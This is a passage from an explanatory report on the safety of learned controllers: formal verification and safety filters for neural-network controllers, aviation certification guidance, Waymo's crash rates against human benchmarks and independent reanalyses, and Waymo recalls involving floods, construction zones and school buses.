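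*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and colleagues, 2016) proposed replacing the table with neural networks trained to reproduce its scores. The version that Katz and colleagues studied has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Together they need less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft.

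A table is easy to inspect at its grid points, but a network may output anything for inputs between its training examples. Katz and colleagues therefore formulated ten properties the networks should have and tried to prove them. They proved that, for every input in the specified range, 42 networks do not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also proved that one network advises a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Their tool found inputs that violated some of the other properties.

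All ten properties concern a single output from a network, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories, each of which changes the geometry for the next. For example, a right turn and then a left turn a few seconds later may each be reasonable when advised, but together leave the aircraft on its original course.

Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight. They rounded the state before passing it to the networks, so that a finite number of inputs covered all encounters. They could then run the networks on those inputs instead of splitting the inputs into cases and bounding the outputs for each. From there, they worked backwards from collisions to the encounters that could lead to them. When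 this did not prove safety, they made the rounding finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to a collision.

The collisions occur even under favourable assumptions, without a faulty sensor or an unusual manoeuvre by the intruder, which makes this a strong result. The same assumptions would have weakened a proof of safety, because real sensors make errors and real intruders can turn. The result shows that earlier proofs about individual networks, though correct and useful, did not establish whether the system prevents collisions. The networks were made from an early prototype, so the finding does not show that the finished system is unsafe.

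### Motions that never settle

A proof can also establish that a fault exists. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* looked for runs that never reach their goal in two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. An evolutionary search, similar in purpose to falsification, first found starting states with very poor scores. A program then searched near those states for a repeating motion and proved that an exact one exists close to the one it computed. The proof bounds every rounding error with an interval, so the motion cannot be an artefact of the computer's limited precision.

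The study compared deep networks with simpler controllers derived from networks, including short formulas, which are attractive because engineers can read and inspect them. On the pendulum, a published formula and a deep network had nearly the same average score in the simulator used for training. The researchers then changed only the numerical method the simulator uses to compute the motion. The scores are averages over 100 runs, and zero is the best possible.

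| Controller | Training simulator | Other numerical method |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Small network, 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |

The study proved that, under the second method, the formula has a repeating motion that never brings the pendulum upright. Another formula has such a motion even in the simulator it was trained in. For one formula, the search found a run of 1,000 steps that scored −9,870, the same score as a pendulum that hangs straight down throughout.

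The results for the deep networks are milder. On the pendulum, the search found no stable repeating motion for the deep network. With the pole on the cart, the researchers proved only that a small oscillation persists. The search found much worse runs there when they halved the simulator's time step, but they could not prove the scores. The network had layers of 400 and 300 neurons, and the wrapping effect made the intervals grow too fast over the long runs.

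These results count against the idea that replacing a network with a readable formula makes a controller safer. The formula is easier to analyse, which is why the proofs succeeded, but it behaved worse. Both benchmarks are small simulated systems, and the harmful motions often appeared only after a change in the simulator. A real pendulum has no numerical method to change, but a controller that fails after such a small change may also fail on a machine that differs slightly from the simulation.

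### The size of systems within reach

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, includes a category for physical systems controlled by neural networks. Most benchmarks in this category have a handful of state variables, and one of the larger ones, a quadrotor model, has 12. Kresse and colleagues took two of their three test problems from this category, a spacecraft docking in two dimensions and a navigating car. They name handling higher dimensions as the most important challenge ahead. Verifying a car that drives by camera would also require a model of the image the camera takes in each state.

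When verification fails, the program ReachECO goes back one step at a time from the failed proof until it finds a point where a different command leads to safety. It changes the controller only there and runs the verification again. Blocking only the last command before a collision is often useless, because the car may already be moving too fast to stop, and retraining the network may introduce new faults elsewhere.

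This requires a controller that divides the states into a finite number of cells and gives the same command throughout each cell, so the program can change the command in one cell without affecting the others. On a cruise-control task with a car ahead, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. It took 19 seconds on average when given only the requirement that the cars must not touch. The researchers also trained conventional networks for another 200,000 steps to meet the safety requirement, but none was safe in all tests.

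The navigating car shows the difference between testing and proof. Its controller completed 1,000 random runs without a violation, yet the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The random runs had almost never visited some of the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues don't know whether these cells contained rare real failures or whether the computed reachable sets were too large. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, so both explanations are possible.

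### Proving a safeguard instead of the network

Engineers can avoid most of these difficulties by making a simpler component responsible for safety. Sha (2001) described the best-known arrangement, the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method of linear programming), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time. A (second) simpler controller is provably safe within a known region, and a switch gives it control before the machine leaves that region.

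The proof then covers the plain controller, the switch and the model of the plant. It requires no assumptions about the high-performance controller, which may be a network of any size. Developers can also retrain the network without repeating the proof, which they could not do if the proof were about the network itself.

A safety filter intervenes more gently. At every step it takes the network's command and looks for the nearest command that keeps the next state inside a safe set S:

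minimise |u − u_network| such that the next state lies in S

If the network's command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. The filter can work indefinitely only if every state in S has at least one permitted command that keeps the plant in S. Control engineers call a set with this property control invariant.

For the plant x′ = 1.2x + u with an actuator limited to |u| ≤ 0.7, the largest set in which the state can be kept indefinitely is |x| ≤ 3.5. Suppose the state is 3 and the network commands u = 0. The next state would be 3.6, so the safety filter replaces the command with −0.1, which gives 3.5. If the network commands −0.7, the next state is 2.9 and the filter leaves the command unchanged.

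A filter of this kind lets the network run right up to the edge. To act earlier, an engineer can limit how fast the remaining distance to the edge may shrink. If it may shrink by at most half per step, then from x = 3, where the distance is 0.5, the next state may be at most 3.25. The filter must then apply at least −0.35. Schoellig and colleagues describe this type of condition, called a control barrier function, and two other ways to construct a filter:

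| Method | How it defines safe states | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | computes the largest safe set on a grid before use | computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Control barrier function | uses a function that is zero or positive in the safe set | hard to find for non-linear plants, and the set is usually smaller than necessary |
| Predictive safety filter | looks at each step for a plan that ends in a small set known to be safe | an optimisation problem at every step |

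A predictive filter can also be more cautious than necessary. Suppose its small safe set is |x| ≤ 1, and reaching that set from x = 2.9 takes eight full pushes. A filter that plans only five steps ahead finds no way to reach the set, so it rejects any command leading to 2.9, although that state is safe.

Schoellig and colleagues tested a filter on a network that was still learning their pole-on-a-cart task, with the added requirement that the cart stay between −1 and 2.4. Without a filter, the network broke this limit. With a filter based on a control barrier function, the cart stayed within the limit throughout training, and the network reached high scores after fewer trials. One likely reason is that the filter kept the network away from states where it could gain little. This was a single simulated example, and the filter had a model of the plant. A filter might also slow learning if it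 blocked commands the network needed to try.

A safeguard guarantees only the limits the engineer wrote into it. It does not ensure that the network does its task. For example, a filter that stops a car from crossing the centre line would leave it stuck behind a double-parked van. A safeguard also needs the system's state as an input. Sensors measure the state directly for the pole on the cart, but a car usually gets its distance to a pedestrian from a trained perception network. If that network misses the pedestrian, a filter that depends on it will let the car drive on.

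### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported in 2024 that learned agents had flown the aircraft in 21 test flights from December 2022, and that the teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other.

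Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agents off, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights. The arrangement resembles Simplex, with people in place of the proven controller. It let the teams try new software often without first proving each version safe.

The flights show that learned agents can control a fast aircraft while the geometry of the task constantly changes. They provide little evidence about rare failures, because 21 flights are too few and the software changed between them. Relying on a human backup also differs from relying on a proven safeguard, because a pilot can recognise dangers that no one wrote into a filter, but nobody can prove that the pilot will react in time.

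### When the safeguard's model is out of date

A filter predicts the next state from its model of the plant. In the one-dimensional example, it predicts that a full push from x = 3 will lead to 2.9. If the load has changed and the true factor is 1.5 instead of 1.2, the state goes to 3.8, then to 5.0 after another full push. The safe set for a factor of 1.5 is only |x| ≤ 1.4, so the plant was already unrecoverable at x = 3, although the filter still calculated a margin.

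An engineer who expects such loads can use |x| ≤ 1.4 from the start. The filter then remains valid for every factor up to 1.5, but it excludes 60% of the range that is safe at the normal load. She could instead update the filter when the load changes, but that works only if the state is within 1.4 at that moment.

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, studied this problem with a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. A network trained by reinforcement learning proposed the commands. A shield, here another name for a safety filter, kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance

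m v² / (2F),

where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the braking force. The shield assumed a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. At a speed of 2, this gives a braking distance of 1. If the brakes deliver only 0.5, the vehicle needs a distance of 4, four times what the shield allows for.

Stolz and colleagues varied the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6, and ran five trained networks 100 times each at every setting. With the old shield, the vehicle collided with obstacles mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. After they entered the new values into the shield, the vehicle had no collisions at any setting. With weak brakes, the updated shield intervened more often. Retraining the network for the changed vehicle made little difference in many settings. They attribute this partly to the vehicle's simplicity.

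Their method links the shield to the engineers' other models of the vehicle, so that changing one of those models automatically updates the shield. This suits a redesign, where someone knows the new mass. When brakes wear out in service, someone has to measure their new force, and the experiment did not include that step. The simulation also had no noise. But the updated part was a formula with a few physical quantities, so the engineers knew exactly which numbers to change, which they would not know with a network.

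### Guarantees when behaviour shifts

Where the model's error is unknown, engineers can estimate it from data using conformal prediction, which does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose an engineer records the largest model error in each of 99 runs and takes the 95th smallest of these values. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its largest error has at least a 95% chance of staying within this value. A filter can use the value as its safety margin.

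Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, show that this reasoning can fail because changing the margin also changes the behaviour it depends on. With a new margin, the filter issues different commands and the plant visits different states, where the model may be less accurate.

They give an example with one state, which must not fall below zero. The model is ẋ = u, but the true plant is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so it moves in the opposite direction from the model. The recorded runs all use the command u = −1. The model predicts that the state will fall, but it rises, and every run is safe. The engineer measures the errors, which are large. With runs that last one unit of time and a target of 95%, the margin comes to about 6.3. To keep the state well above zero, the filter now applies a large positive command near zero.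 The true plant responds by moving down, and the state leaves the safe set, although the system was safe without the filter.

The remedy is to change the controller in small steps and record new runs after each one. Before the next step, the engineer calculates how much the planned change could increase the model error and adds that amount to the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call the permitted increase a distribution shift budget and prove that the probability of safety then holds from one version to the next. The calculation requires knowing how sensitive the closed loop is to a change in commands. It covers the shift caused by the controller's own behaviour but not, for example, a sudden change in the weather.

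*L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) deals with differences between the model and the real plant. It adds a fast correcting controller to an existing one and proves a limit on how far the distribution of real states can move from the distribution that the model predicts. The limit is on the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance the predicted states would have to move to match the real ones. If this distance is at most 0.5 metres, predicted and real positions can be paired so that at most 10% of the pairs are more than 5 metres apart, and a planner can leave room for that error.

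The correcting part builds on L1 adaptive control, which has flown on a small-scale NASA transport aircraft and on a Learjet. Those flights are evidence for the older method but not for the new guarantee for distributions. Both guarantees allow change up to a limit instead of assuming that nothing changes, and someone still has to justify that limit.

### What aviation authorities accept

To certify conventional flight software, developers trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it. This does not work for a network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out alternatives in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data cover them, verify the trained network, and monitor it in use. The guidance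 covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, but does not yet cover reinforcement learning or networks that continue to learn in service.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is similarly gradual. It distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep changing, and the FAA plans to gain experience with less critical uses first. An industry standard, ASTM F3269, instead describes using a conventional monitor and backup to limit what a complex function can do. An applicant who follows it applies the strictest assurance to the monitor and backup, so the network does not need to be proved safe as long as they can correct its errors.

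## Crash rates of automated cars on public roads

Crash counts from public roads record how real cars fare in real traffic, so unlike proofs and safety filters, they do not depend on a model of the machine and its surroundings. The largest such record for cars without a human driver comes from Waymo's taxi service, whose vehicles combine trained networks with maps, several kinds of sensor and remote staff.

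### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes on these miles with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo's crashes / expected | Reduction (95% interval) |
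|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 / 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 / 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 / 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 13 / 288 | 95% (92–98%) |

The rates and reductions are Waymo's. The crash counts are calculated from them, and the intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming the human rate is exact. The intervals therefore account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark.

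Waymo's researchers have published their comparisons with human driving in peer-reviewed papers. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues reported 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by the same group, extends the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions.

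The current data show the same pattern. These are the numbers of injury crashes for the main types:

| Type of crash | Expected from humans | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

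Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear, and in most such crashes another driver probably hit the Waymo car from behind. A better controller can prevent only some of these rear impacts, for example by braking earlier and more gently.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo knows its own crashes and miles, but nobody records every human crash. Its researchers estimate the human rate in five steps:

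1. They take police-reported crashes and total mileage from official records for the counties where Waymo operates.
2. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
3. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most.
5. For injury crashes, they add an estimate of those that nobody reported to the police, based on a national finding that 32% go unreported.

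An automated fleet's crash rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers rather than crashes per mile. The two differ because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using 1.9 for the comparison would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

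The correction for unreported injuries multiplies the human rate by 1/(1 − 0.32), or 1.47. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) described the gap between expected and actual crashes as 841 injury crashes prevented; without the correction, the gap would be about 513. Waymo's advantage does not depend on the correction, since the airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without it.

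### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, removed minor incidents from the driverless cars' record instead of adding unreported crashes to the human one. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. An opened airbag always counted as a reason to call, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually didn't.

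The researchers began with 1,692 incident reports from several companies for 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, mostly because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or there had been no real crash. Of the remaining 736, they judged that 22% might have led to a police report.

The choice of which incidents to count changes the result more than any other. Waymo's cars had 372 of the 736 incidents while driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 7.4 incidents per million miles, 83% above the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, but the human rate includes only police-reported crashes. Only 64 of the 372 Waymo incidents might have led to a police report, and counting just those gives 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate.

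| Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Three crashes with cyclists are too few to tell whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than human drivers. Waymo's later data are much clearer, with nine injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

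The researchers judged each crash subjectively, but the federal reports allow a partial check because they also record whether the police were involved. Police were involved in 68% of the incidents coded as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the others. Together these shares come to about 180 incidents, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. This suggests that their count is not too high, although Teoh and colleagues take the shares as a sign that, if anything, it is. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 incidents. Using that number instead of 64 would still put Waymo's rate about 59% below the human one.

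### San Francisco and the choice of area

The two human benchmarks can also be compared city by city. This table shows human injury crashes per million miles, including fatal ones:

| City | Waymo's benchmark | The same without the correction for unreported crashes | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
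| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the benchmarks nearly agree once the correction is removed. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues. This is probably mainly because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised region, which includes Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself during the study years. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, and Waymo's benchmark gives those districts more weight. The official mileage for the region also changed sharply in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be an error in the data.

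Waymo's narrower area is the better match in principle, but its claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on using that area. In the comparison least favourable to Waymo, its own injury rate is 0.67 and the IIHS rate is 1.28. Waymo's cars would then have 48% fewer injury crashes, even though the 0.67 includes minor injuries that the IIHS researchers would have left out.

### Objections and replies

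Driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people can get hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across all operators that report to NHTSA. Among driverless crashes above a certain severity, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car was occupied, 44% of crashes caused an injury, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference.

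Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the whole advantage. The size of the reduction in injuries is less certain, because nobody publishes separate mileage for occupied and empty cars. A city might also count having fewer people exposed to crashes as a real benefit, unless the empty trips add much traffic.

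Another objection is that the human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted people, and many drive old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics see the results mainly as evidence for automatic emergency braking. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. No one has similar data for sober and attentive drivers, because official mileage figures do not separate them from the rest. As Teoh and colleagues point out, a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a car safe.

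The raw data also come from the companies. Waymo supplies its own mileage, even to the IIHS researchers, and operators write the crash descriptions. Jang compared these descriptions with separate records of where the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other party. A language model that read only the descriptions reached the same conclusion in seven of them. Some descriptions also failed to mention that an airbag had deployed, which led the model to judge 18% of the airbag crashes too minor for a police report.

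Such omissions could make automated cars look less responsible for crashes than they are. Jang therefore used the contact points to study rear-end crashes. For every 100 severe enough crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, the automated car hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times (95% interval 5 to 23). Human drivers hit others from behind as often as they are hit. Jang found no sign in the data that automated cars were causing others to hit them by braking abruptly, which would make this ratio look better than it should.

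Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that dashboards of averages can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, Infobae reports. Waymo's data include crashes in which someone drives into a stopped Waymo car, but not cases where a Waymo car blocks a fire engine or where two other vehicles swerve around it and hit each other. Crash records for human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact, so the comparison is fair on this point, but neither figure measures the whole effect on traffic.

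### Too few miles for deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare on these roads that even Waymo's mileage gives little information about how its rate compares with that of human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles in the study would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but there would be a 33% chance of that even if its cars had the same rate as human drivers.

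At the same rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars had been involved in at most one, that would be good evidence of a lower rate, since the chance of so few would otherwise be below 2%. The chance of three or fewer would be 15%, which is too high to rule out luck. Waymo's data show about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, but do not separate the two. They also leave out cases for which Waymo could not obtain the police report in time.

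Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Their total has almost reached the 272 million miles that the rule of three requires, but that distance is enough only if no deaths have occurred.

The reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate plausible, and Waymo's simulated reconstructions of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, are further evidence for it. The Waymo system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructions of human crashes cannot include deaths that only an automated car would cause.

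### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's driver-assistance system can steer, accelerate and brake, but a human has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The industry calls this Level 2. A crash rate for a Level 2 car describes the system and its driver together. Waymo's cars are Level 4, meaning they drive without human supervision under set conditions.

Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its drivers correct 99% of them. Another makes one every 100,000 miles, but its drivers trust it more and correct only 90%. Cars with either system crash once every million miles. Without drivers to correct the errors, the first would crash ten times as often as the second. The crash rate can help someone decide whether to buy either car, but it cannot show which network is more predictable.

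Human supervision also brings risks. IIHS warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of watching a machine wears down attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Drivers also decide when to switch the system on. If they use it mostly on motorways in good weather, the miles it drives are easier than the average mile driven by people.

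Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 crash reports in the federal data. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. The number of reports is weak evidence for either explanation, because companies do not have to publish the miles driven with the system on.

Tesla's crash data are also incomplete, as NHTSA reported in 2024 when it closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. Tesla learns of many crashes through data the car transmits, but a car may have no mobile connection, or the crash may destroy its antenna. Tesla received data mainly for crashes violent enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and according to NHTSA, airbags open in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The agency concluded that these gaps left the true crash rate with Autopilot uncertain.

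If a company compared only its airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes of human-driven cars, a car of exactly average safety would seem to crash 82% less often. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is also 82%, but this is a coincidence, because Waymo compares both its airbag crashes and its injury crashes with human crashes of the same type.

Tesla has also begun to run driverless taxis, which would be easier to compare with Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage data. A count of Tesla's taxi crashes cannot be turned into a comparable rate without miles by city and a clear division between supervised and driverless trips.

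### Predictable on average

Waymo's record allows a simple test of predictability. By the end of 2025 its cars had driven about 170 million miles, and Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Six months and 100 million miles later, the cumulative figure was still 82%, so the reduction over the new miles must have been about the same. A forecast based on the earlier record would have been close, even though the software changed during those six months.

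The crash rate also varies fairly little between cities. Waymo's cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in the five areas, while its human benchmarks range from 1.95 to 6.71. This is evidence that a system with large learned parts need not behave erratically. Over many trips, its failures can be regular enough for an insurer to set a price.

A new software fault may not noticeably change the average crash rate. If an update introduced an error that caused one injury crash every 10 million miles, it would add ten crashes over 100 million miles to the roughly 67 expected at Waymo's usual rate. That expected count can vary by about 16 in either direction by chance, so the error would probably not be detectable from the total. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because smaller groups would give less certain results, and it relies on separate safety tests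 to approve each new version.

The crash record also reflects the whole service, so part of the low rate may come from laser sensors, maps, hand-written rules, careful maintenance or the choice of streets. Remote staff can also give the car information in unusual situations. An outside audit found that Waymo's arrangement follows industry practice, but the federal crash data do not distinguish remote advice from remote steering. To measure what the network contributes, someone would have to run the same cars on the same streets with a conventional planner.

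The rate also may not apply under other conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it had driven few miles, and its cities have little snow. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars drove on slower streets. Teoh and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for Waymo's future cities or for other companies. IIHS president David Harkey says federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Reading every crash report by hand worked for 736 incidents, but it will take too long as the fleets grow.

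## Recalls and investigations of single failures

Recall filings and investigations are more useful than crash rates for learning why a car failed in a particular place, because a crash rate averages over millions of miles. In the United States, a company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA, and the repair counts as a recall even if it is only a software update. The number of vehicles recalled can be much larger than the number of failures, because all of Waymo's cars of one generation run much the same software and a single failure on one road can lead to a recall of the whole fleet.

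### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas (Miami Herald, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*). According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

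A car should slow down for a puddle, but one that stopped for every puddle would block traffic in heavy rain. The software therefore has to distinguish shallow water from deep water, or stop when it can't. Waymo has not published how its software does this, and the cause field in the filing is blank.

On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This first remedy did not change how the cars respond to water, and Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final one. The restriction protects a car only where somebody expects a flood. In May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

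### Cones on the freeway

Another recall that spring concerned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones beside a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

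Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote help available. Its cars began to return to the freeways on 25 June.

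The failures came in groups, probably because copies of the same software respond alike to the same layout of cones. If human drivers each misread a layout once in 1,000 times, independently of one another, seven in a row will almost never all misread it. But when cars run identical software, the second may be nearly certain to repeat the first one's mistake. The 13 events in April and May fell on three days, so they may amount to as few as three independent failures. Calculations that treat every mile as a separate trial, such as the rule of three, are also less reliable when failures are grouped this way.

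The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic the next day. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. It said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

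These incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the ones in May, so the repair was incomplete. The June software may still have helped, but nobody has published how many construction zones the cars passed correctly before and after it. According to the June filing, the new software improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A police slowdown on an open freeway, as in the second incident, might not meet that condition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the ban will stay until Waymo has demonstrated that its cars can safely handle both construction zones and emergency vehicles.

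### School buses and a repair that did not hold

Drivers in all 50 states must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains the fault in unusual detail.

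Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This design had not caused cars to pass stopped school buses before August 2025, when Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The new software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove past the extended stop arm to clear the way.

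A feature with a long record of harmless use became dangerous after a change elsewhere in the software. Treating miles driven with an older version as evidence that a new one is safe carries this risk. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November they updated every car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over moving out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

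Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, and said the company refused. Waymo tested its software with the district's buses in December, but *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the count had reached 24 by mid-January.

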